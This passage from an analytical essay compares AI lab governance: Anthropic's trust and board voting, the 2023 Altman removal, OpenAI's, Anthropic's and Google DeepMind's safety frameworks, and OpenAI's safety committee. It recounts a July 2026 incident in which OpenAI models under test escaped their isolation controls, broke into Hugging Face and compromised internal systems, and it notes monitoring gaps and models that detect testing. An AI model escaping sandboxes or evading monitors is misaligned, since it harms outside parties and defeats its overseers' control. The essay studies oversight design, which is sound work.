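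By early October 2026, the trust had the power to fill four of the seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three of these seats as held by Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors holding preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi.

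Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees. In principle, this prevents the company from controlling appointments, but the trust agreement was not public at that point, and loops notes that it might contain further rules on selection.

Anthropic's trustees do not fully match its description of who should serve. Its filing refers to trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them built a career in AI safety, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The expertise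 criterion would probably count as "adjusted" in Cole's terms.

The rule on financial independence also has a gap, because a trustee may have no stake in the company and still hope to work there. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar acted improperly, but if the trust has a waiting period for such moves, it did not prevent this one.

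### Changing the trust's powers, before and after the listing

Outsiders have argued for years about whether shareholders could take away the trust's powers. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, noted that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms the company had not published. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported some of those terms from documents filed in Delaware, which required a stockholder vote above a defined threshold to change the trust's position in the charter. In the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, however, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, and the trust's share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. From this, loops infers that any way of dissolving the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

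Anthropic's public listing changed the rules again. In September, The Information reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve special voting rights for its founders (*Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). At the time, at least one of the trust's five seats and one of its four board seats were empty. Anthropic completed the offering in November at $83 a share, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

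Under the new arrangement in the October filing, the trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of directors. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Preferred investors therefore appear to have lost the seat they used to fill on their own. The founders' ordinary shares amount to roughly a tenth of the company, according to Lichtenberg's figures, so the Class F share gives them far more votes than their investment would.

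Two conditions limit the founders' power. If most of them can't agree how to vote the special share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to replace the directors the trust does not elect.

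The trust is now well protected from outside investors, who cannot outvote the founders, but it looks less protected from insiders. Employees hold another class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on certain matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust has final say over the board only while those two groups accept its choices, or after enough founders have left.

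The trust's influence is also indirect. Popular AI notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors who will question a release.

Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, on that committee. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both from outside the company.

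### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers serious findings to internal councils. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president for responsibility, chaired one. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief scientist for artificial general intelligence, led another. The framework names the councils but doesn't specify how many members they have, who picks the members or how members leave. An ordinary corporate hierarchy sits above the councils. Google owns the lab, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

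Meta's 2025 framework leaves release decisions to senior leaders and creates no safety post with its own boundary rule. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could replace them. In its 2025 framework, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. This is a plan for a position rule, and a coder needs evidence that somebody holds the post before treating it as more than a plan.

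A short written record doesn't prove that these companies take less care in practice. It does leave outsiders with little to check.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used a boundary rule to dismiss the company's chief executive, but he returned five days later. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Shareholders did not elect the directors, and a majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive or remove a fellow director. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat.

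Three directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. Six remained: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders had four votes, a majority of the six but not of the earlier board of nine.

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. The public announcement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and offered no examples. Microsoft's leaders learned of the decision shortly before everyone else. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, who had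 run the video-streaming site Twitch.

By then investors and senior staff were pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and was willing to take their colleagues too. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Their letter demanded that the directors resign. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

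Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing the affair.

OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, the directors had acted within their discretion, and Altman's conduct had not required his removal. WilmerHale also concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision, but Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. Whichever account is right, the board was not deciding on a release that week, so the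 episode is much better evidence about removing people than about stopping model releases.

Sutskever gave a fuller account under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He wrote a memo of about 50 pages at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty and drawing heavily on material from Murati. He thought the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and then campaigned to undo it, so he had reasons to blame the process. Still, his testimony shows that a director considered board members' friendships with Altman before trying to use the board's written power to remove him.

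One reading of the episode is that the rule failed. By Monday almost nobody at OpenAI was treating Altman's dismissal as final, so the board's written power was no longer a rule in use. Three of the four directors who had used that power lost their seats for good, and anyone on a later board who considers dismissing a popular chief executive knows this.

The other reading is that the rule worked but the directors used it badly. Altman lost his job on the Friday, and the summary of WilmerHale's review supports the view that the directors had the authority to remove him. No court reversed the decision, no shareholder had the votes to do so, and the directors themselves agreed to the settlement. But they had acted without making a detailed public case, warning the partner that supplied their computing power, or finding a successor the staff would accept. Better-prepared directors might have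 kept enough employees on their side.

The second reading explains the speed of the collapse better, but it makes the rule look stronger than it was. Removing a chief executive also means installing another, and for that the board depended on people outside the boundary rule. Shear held the title for about two days while most of his employees were preparing to leave. A more persuasive announcement might have reduced their number, but Microsoft's offer, which made the threat credible, would have remained. An analyst of any removal rule should therefore list who can vote, who can quit and where they could go.

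Overseers should still be removable, because directors can misuse their power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker whose independent directors could damage its owner, Unilever, which could not easily remove them. The difficulty is giving the power to replace directors to someone other than the executives they supervise.

The 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's Foundation clear written power over the company's directors, but staff could again threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees could outvote the trust, so they would not need such a threat to defeat it.

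### Signs that a post is nominal

A post is nominal if it exists on paper but its holder cannot affect the decision it is supposed to check. Vacancy is the easiest sign to verify. When all seven seats on Anthropic's board were filled, directors elected by the trust had a majority of four to three. After Kreps left, the board was split three to three, and under the charter the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trust therefore lacked its intended majority for at least four months before the listing. A coder should record how long each post has been empty, who was responsible for filling it and what happened to the votes in the meantime.

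A product executive in a safety post is a more ambiguous sign. Such a person understands the system and may be able to get engineers to fix a problem quickly, but may also have promised customers a launch date. It is better to ask whether the person's other duties include delivering the model under review than to rely on their job title. This question applies to a chief operating officer who chairs a safety council and to any SAG member who manages a product team. If the answer is yes, the next question is whether a rule makes them step aside for that decision.

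A safety reviewer's independence is most doubtful when the person under review can remove the reviewer at will. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) comes close to this on paper, since the chief executive appoints its members, can decline to reappoint them after a year and makes the decisions they advise on. Even so, dismissing a respected safety official can harm the company if colleagues would protest or resign, so a post may be fairly secure even if the written rule protecting it is weak. The best evidence of independence would be what happened to people who disagreed. If a SAG member opposed a launch and the chief executive reappointed them the following year, that would be stronger evidence than a clause guaranteeing their independence.

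## What the safety frameworks permit, require and cover

Even a safety reviewer who can't be dismissed needs rules to enforce, and in a safety framework these are mostly choice and scope rules. OpenAI's rules are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. The other two large labs with detailed frameworks revised theirs more recently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

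### From threshold to duty

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework uses the verb "require" for three measures at this level: security controls on the model, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use. Only the first two apply to High biological ability, and only the security controls apply to High ability in self-improvement. A general clause still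 requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys any High model, but the framework's table barely specifies what those safeguards are for self-improvement.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt" development of the model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying these is easier than meeting the standard, but a separate clause also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not finished the update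 when it concluded in August 2026 that its model Astra might be Critical.

Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation, so that two years' progress happens in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year (3 × 3), a doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

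Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic "will" complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test the model's alignment, and publish the findings with at least one outside review. None of these duties is worded as a condition of release. A separate column, which recommends what the whole industry "should" do, sets a more demanding standard. It calls for a "strong argument" that, among other things, even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic declines to commit to this standard unilaterally.

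An appendix turns part of the recommendation into a duty, depending on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it "will delay" development and deployment as needed until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will also delay as needed and must match their precautions. Neither duty applies if even one close competitor is careless. The first version of the policy had no such exception and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

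A model crosses Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The lab also sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff "will assess" how close it is to the cyber threshold and draw up a response plan. If the model has crossed the cyber threshold, they develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. External deployments "take place only after" what the framework calls the appropriate governance function accepts that argument. This rule firmly bans external release before review, but it lets the reviewers decide how much risk is acceptable.

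### Must, may and "aim to"

The table sorts some of the main clauses by the force of their wording.

| Lab | Must | May | Aim to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Have adequate safeguards before deploying a High model; halt development of a Critical one until it has specified safeguards | Adjust safeguards if a rival goes without them | Keep the safety group's recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" |
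| Anthropic | Keep up its existing "ASL-3" protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons; delay in two competitive situations | Pause in any other situation | Meet the public goals in its safety roadmap, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Google DeepMind | Hold back external release of a model past a threshold until reviewers accept the risk | Skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers | Tell governments about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

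A requirement can be mandatory but vague about the outcome. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the passages on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That is largely right about borderline cases, but the clause still matters in clear ones, because an employee who can show that the safeguards don't work can cite a rule against release.

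Some duties can be met in more than one way. When Anthropic describes its protections in a Risk Report, an assessment it publishes every three to six months, it "will" either keep to that description or report noteworthy deviations. A coder who looked only at the word "will" would record a duty to maintain the protections, but Anthropic can also comply by disclosing that it changed them. It also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

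A permission may also restate what was already allowed. Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 to clarify that it remains free to pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. No rule had prevented such a pause, so Ostrom's default condition already allowed it. The clarification may help if shareholders object to a pause, but it gives nobody the right to demand one.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

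At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs of dangerous ability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that the model is not High. Scores above them don't automatically make the model High, since the determination "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

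Suppose the indicative threshold on a biology test is 70 percent and a model scores 78. The SAG might learn that some of the questions had leaked into the training data and reasonably decide that the score overstates the model's ability. It could also use the same discretion to explain away an inconvenient result. Whether a score triggers a duty therefore depends almost entirely on the SAG's judgement, and the text doesn't specify how strong the contrary evidence must be.

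OpenAI appears to apply its threshold rule more strictly than the wording requires. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European law, says OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company did so again with Astra. This puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. In Cole's terms, the threshold rule is "adjusted" in the cautious direction. However, the evidence is OpenAI's own account, and the company could abandon this practice without amending the Preparedness Framework.

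At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that depends on it. A July 2026 amendment shows how much a definition can matter. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while other causes halved it, leaving overall progress at the old rate, Anthropic would not consider the second test for automated research met, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. This reading fits a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a lab could have handed over much of its research to AI by then. The test of whether models can replace the whole research staff would have to catch that case.

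Google DeepMind's framework does not identify its "appropriate governance function", and it accepts that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall, but finds its new governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Labs have good reasons not to let a test score alone decide how a model is classified. Tests become outdated, and some models can recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or trigger precautions too early. A default rule would keep most of the SAG's flexibility while treating a model that exceeds an indicative threshold as High unless the SAG records its reasons for deciding otherwise. The SAG could still reject a bad test,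 and a later reviewer could check its reasons.

### The marginal-risk clause

Safeguards cost money and frustrate legitimate users, so a lab may question their value once a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them. OpenAI's framework deals with this through a permission. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" it, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that category. It must meet three conditions:

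1. It assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The case for the clause is that one lab's safeguards do little good if attackers can use another lab's model. If a rival has published a downloadable model that readily helps with bioweapons, a would-be terrorist whom OpenAI's model refuses can use that one, while a vaccine researcher with a legitimate question still gets a refusal. Anthropic argues more broadly in its own policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. A lab under pressure might also repeal or quietly break a rule that ignored competitors,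 whereas the clause at least requires it to act in public.

However, OpenAI itself judges whether the increase in risk is "meaningful", and small increases can add up. Five adjustments that each raised the risk by 5 percent might look negligible individually, but together they would raise it by about 28 percent (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). The third condition also ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful competitor, because safeguards slightly better than that competitor's would satisfy it. If every lab had such a clause, one reckless release could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to restore the old safeguards if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model.

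The argument for adjusting is strongest when the rival's model is equally capable, widely available and impossible to recall. The clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released. The argument is much weaker there, because outside attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. Limiting the clause to released models would remove the least defensible case.

Another passage may let OpenAI avoid the conditions. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards. OpenAI may intend this only as background for the marginal-risk clause, but read by itself, the passage lets a competitor's weak safeguards influence an ordinary review without any public acknowledgement.

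If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. In that case, the report must also cover the competition and what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. Google DeepMind lists rivals' safeguards among the ordinary factors in its assessment of misuse risk, and notes that if similar models have few protections, the risk its own release adds is "likely low". It requires no special approval or public notice when it relies on this reasoning. OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter than Google DeepMind's, but unlike Anthropic's, it involves nobody outside management.

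### Which models and uses the rules reach

The frameworks cover public releases most fully and training least.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New public model | Tests before deployment | Regular Risk Report; separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Assessment before the first external release |
| Update to a model | Covered if it might reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Same rules as for a new model | New assessment if added ability could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk |
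| Internal use | Agents that substantially advance the frontier | Models with significantly greater misalignment or research risks | "High-risk" internal deployment, for misalignment and AI research risks only |
| Training | Selected checkpoints if forecasts suggest severe risk; safeguards for Critical models | The scaling officer approves "relevant" development decisions | Security measures |
| Who settles doubtful cases | SAG | Responsible scaling officer | No named person or body |

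OpenAI's rule is partly circular because it applies to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, so somebody has to estimate a model's abilities before deciding whether to test them. The framework's examples reduce this problem by including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. If OpenAI has found a model to be below High, smaller models derived from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

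A lab could cross a threshold through a series of small updates, none large enough to require a new assessment. Google DeepMind guards against this by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed, so small gains add up. But a new assessment is required only if the lab also believes the gain could materially undermine the earlier justification.

The labs' rules for internal use address different dangers. Google DeepMind's rules require misuse safeguards for the external deployment of a model that could help outsiders carry out cyberattacks, but not for its internal deployment or further development. Security measures to prevent theft apply in all three cases. The lab considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater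 misalignment or research risks than those it has already analysed. Staff may be using the model throughout that period, so publishing the analysis is not a condition for starting internal use.

Scope rules also determine which harms count. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework for legal compliance includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An accident that killed 60 people would therefore fall under the compliance framework but probably not the Preparedness Framework. The compliance framework also covers manipulation, whereas version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes that decision, arguing that society could not deal with a Critical level of persuasive ability,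 even with advance warning. OpenAI argues that many such risks need responses across society and that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. That seems reasonable for ordinary political spam, but less so for the extreme ability that the old threshold described, because monitoring would begin only after people had been exposed to it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Because the harm occurred before OpenAI had released the models,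 even a perfect rule on releases would not have prevented it.

The test exposed a weakness in the order of the framework's steps. To measure a model's abilities, testers are supposed to use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tools. The SAG decides which safeguards the model needs only after reading the results, so a new model may be at its least restricted before anyone has decided how dangerous it is.

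OpenAI had anticipated this type of harm. In its framework's entry for High cyber ability, it warns that a model able to work autonomously for long periods might bypass the company's sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and monitoring. The framework also requires network controls and workload isolation for High models, and these apply during development. But the safeguards against misalignment, which are the most relevant here, apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and the framework doesn't specify whether a large test counts as one.

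Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest, namely internal deployments and large training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Its monitors were "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools", where inference means running a trained model.

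OpenAI afterwards defined the scope by activity, and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models above a certain level of ability use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are "expected to pause" the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference computing it covers, which helps explain why a lab might have preferred a narrower rule. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold.

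OpenAI announced these rules in a blog post and promised to add them to the Preparedness Framework. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. "Should" makes this a recommendation, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify it. If the recommendation becomes a "must", training will have its own checkpoint, comparable to the one before release.

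### Would any test result stop a release?

A reader can check whether any framework would oblige the lab to withhold a model after a foreseeable test result. The reader imagines a specific bad result, finds the verb the framework uses for the lab's response, and notes every point at which somebody could still decide to release the model.

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't pass this check at any of the three labs. At OpenAI, the worst rating, Critical, leads to a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and it may release the model once those are in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release two days later, with stronger protections. At Anthropic, a model that could automate all the company's research would trigger a delay only in the two competitive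 situations. At Google DeepMind, a high score would lead to a safety case, which the reviewers could accept.

Evidence that the safeguards don't work comes closer to blocking a release. Suppose testers get past a model's protections against bioweapons help in nine attempts out of ten. OpenAI's SAG could hardly find that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and the company's framework forbids deployment without safeguards that do. But the framework also makes the chief executive or a designee responsible for "accepting any residual risks", which lets management argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. Anthropic would break its promise to keep its protections at least as robust as before if the earlier ones had performed better. Google DeepMind's reviewers would have to reject the safety case unless they decided that the release was small enough or that rival models were no safer.

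A clause would pass the check without qualification if it banned release for as long as an outside team could get working weapon instructions from the model within 40 hours. Neither the chief executive's tolerance for risk nor a competitor's conduct would affect the outcome. But a badly designed test could then hold back a safe model, so the clause would also have to specify who may correct the test and bar them from doing so once the results are in.

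## How separate judgments become one release decision

Several people usually judge a model before its release, and they may read the same test results differently. Aggregation rules determine whose agreement the lab needs and whose view prevails. Ostrom divides these rules into those that treat participants differently, those that treat them alike, and those that set what happens when participants fail to agree.

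Ostrom calls someone an "expert" or a dictator if they can approve or refuse an action without anyone else's consent. They may ask for advice but don't have to. A veto gives less control, since its holder can stop a proposal but can't replace it. Joint consent gives every participant a veto, as with a bank safe deposit box that opens only with two keys held by different people. The "anyone" rule is at the other extreme and lets any one member act for the whole group, as when somebody calls an ambulance.

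The powers to override and to reverse also matter in a lab. An override lets someone go ahead despite an objection, which makes the objection only advisory. A reversal undoes a decision already made. It can work for a model on the lab's own servers, because the lab can cut off access, but it achieves little once people have downloaded the model.

A rule that requires more than one approval needs a fallback for when the approvers disagree, which Ostrom calls a "lack of agreement" rule. For a release, the most important question is whether the lab holds or releases the model while the reviewers are deadlocked. The lab holds it if release requires their approval, and releases it if they only have a right to object.

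There are fallbacks between these two. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its testers expected to have very little time. An OpenAI representative told The Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the plan agreed with company leaders was to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

### Decision charts for three labs

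Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who decides. Together with the main text, it gives this sequence:

1. Staff send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a report on the model's capabilities and, where needed, one on its safeguards.
2. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones or different release conditions.
3. The chief executive or a designee accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the release decision.
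4. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision and demand reports and information.
5. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course "where necessary".

The SAG can therefore advise but cannot veto. Under the framework, it cannot "filibuster" by withholding a recommendation, so its silence has the same effect as its objection.

The appendix also has a fast track for urgent cases, such as a sudden change in what OpenAI understands about a model's safety. The company can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair should coordinate an immediate reaction with the chief executive or designee. The fast track doesn't shorten the review of ordinary launches, and it doesn't let the chair suspend a model alone. An "anyone" rule would suit emergencies better, since a mistaken pause of a few hours usually does much less harm than pausing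 too late.

The table compares OpenAI's arrangement with those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers models that have triggered a review under their developer's safety framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who else must agree | SSC, under a 2025 agreement | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if an argument about rivals' models plays a major role | Nobody named |
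| Who can reverse the decision | Board | Board, under its ordinary authority | Senior management, under its ordinary authority |
| If agreement is missing | Release can go ahead without the SAG; unclear for the SSC | Unclear if the two officials disagree | The model stays inside the lab |

On paper, Google DeepMind has the most cautious fallback, because a model isn't released until the reviewers agree to accept its safety case. However, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers are a council that votes or a single executive, so they can't tell how often disagreement would delay a release.

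Anthropic's wording suggests joint consent, which would give the scaling officer a veto. If the chief executive can settle a disagreement through the ordinary chain of command, the officer is only an adviser. The board and the trust have a clearer veto, but it applies only when competitors' actions play a "major" role in the executives' justification for a release, so it matters who decides whether they did.

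### The SSC's power to stop a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can review decisions and obtain information, but the power to reverse decisions belongs to the full board. The board has had that power since the framework's first version, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The SSC's power to stop a release comes from other documents.

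In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee that could delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters at The Verge. The nonprofit's board formally granted this authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites the consent and confirms that the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is below the risk thresholds that would normally prevent release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among its conditions for not opposing the company's restructuring.

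The SSC can therefore stop models that the Preparedness Framework would let through. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), its chair, Zico Kolter, described a broad remit that includes chatbots' effect on people's mental health, which is far from the mass-casualty harms that the framework covers.

California's agreement also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than a power to halt. The SSC had four members in November 2025, and under Delaware's default rule a board committee acts by majority vote. A two-to-two vote would therefore fail, so a release would go ahead if the SSC only had the power to halt it, but would wait if it needed the SSC's approval.

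OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the 2024 consent, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, has asked it to do all three. Kolter did testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the SSC had often asked for more data before its "final review", and that this had delayed models. If releases wait for that review, the approval right is a rule in use.

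Kolter told O'Brien that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. The agreements also added an outside party with an interest in preserving those powers. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and a court in San Francisco would hear disputes. OpenAI therefore couldn't take away the SSC's powers without first notifying the attorney general, though it could still rewrite its Preparedness Framework on its own.

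The agreements don't oblige the SSC to use its power, however dangerous a model is. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, was "cautiously optimistic" in O'Brien's article but said the commitments could turn out to be "just the words on paper". Capacity is one reason for doubt. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff. Calvin signed that review, so it is not independent of his view, but OpenAI could easily settle the staffing question by publishing a headcount.

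### How the rule changes the errors

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) provides a simple way to compare such rules. In its model, reviewers sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. A project in a hierarchy needs approval at every level, while in what the paper calls a polyarchy, any one reviewer can accept it. The same reviewers will make different errors under the two rules.

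The following numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates of any lab's performance. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each passes a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.1.

- If both of two reviewers must agree, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- If either can approve it, the probability is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36.
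- If one reviewer only advises, and an executive overrides half of all objections, it is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.60.

| Rule | Dangerous models released, per 100 | Safe models blocked, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 10 |
| Both of two must agree | 4 | 19 |
| Either of two can approve | 36 | 1 |
| All of three must agree | 0.8 | 27 |
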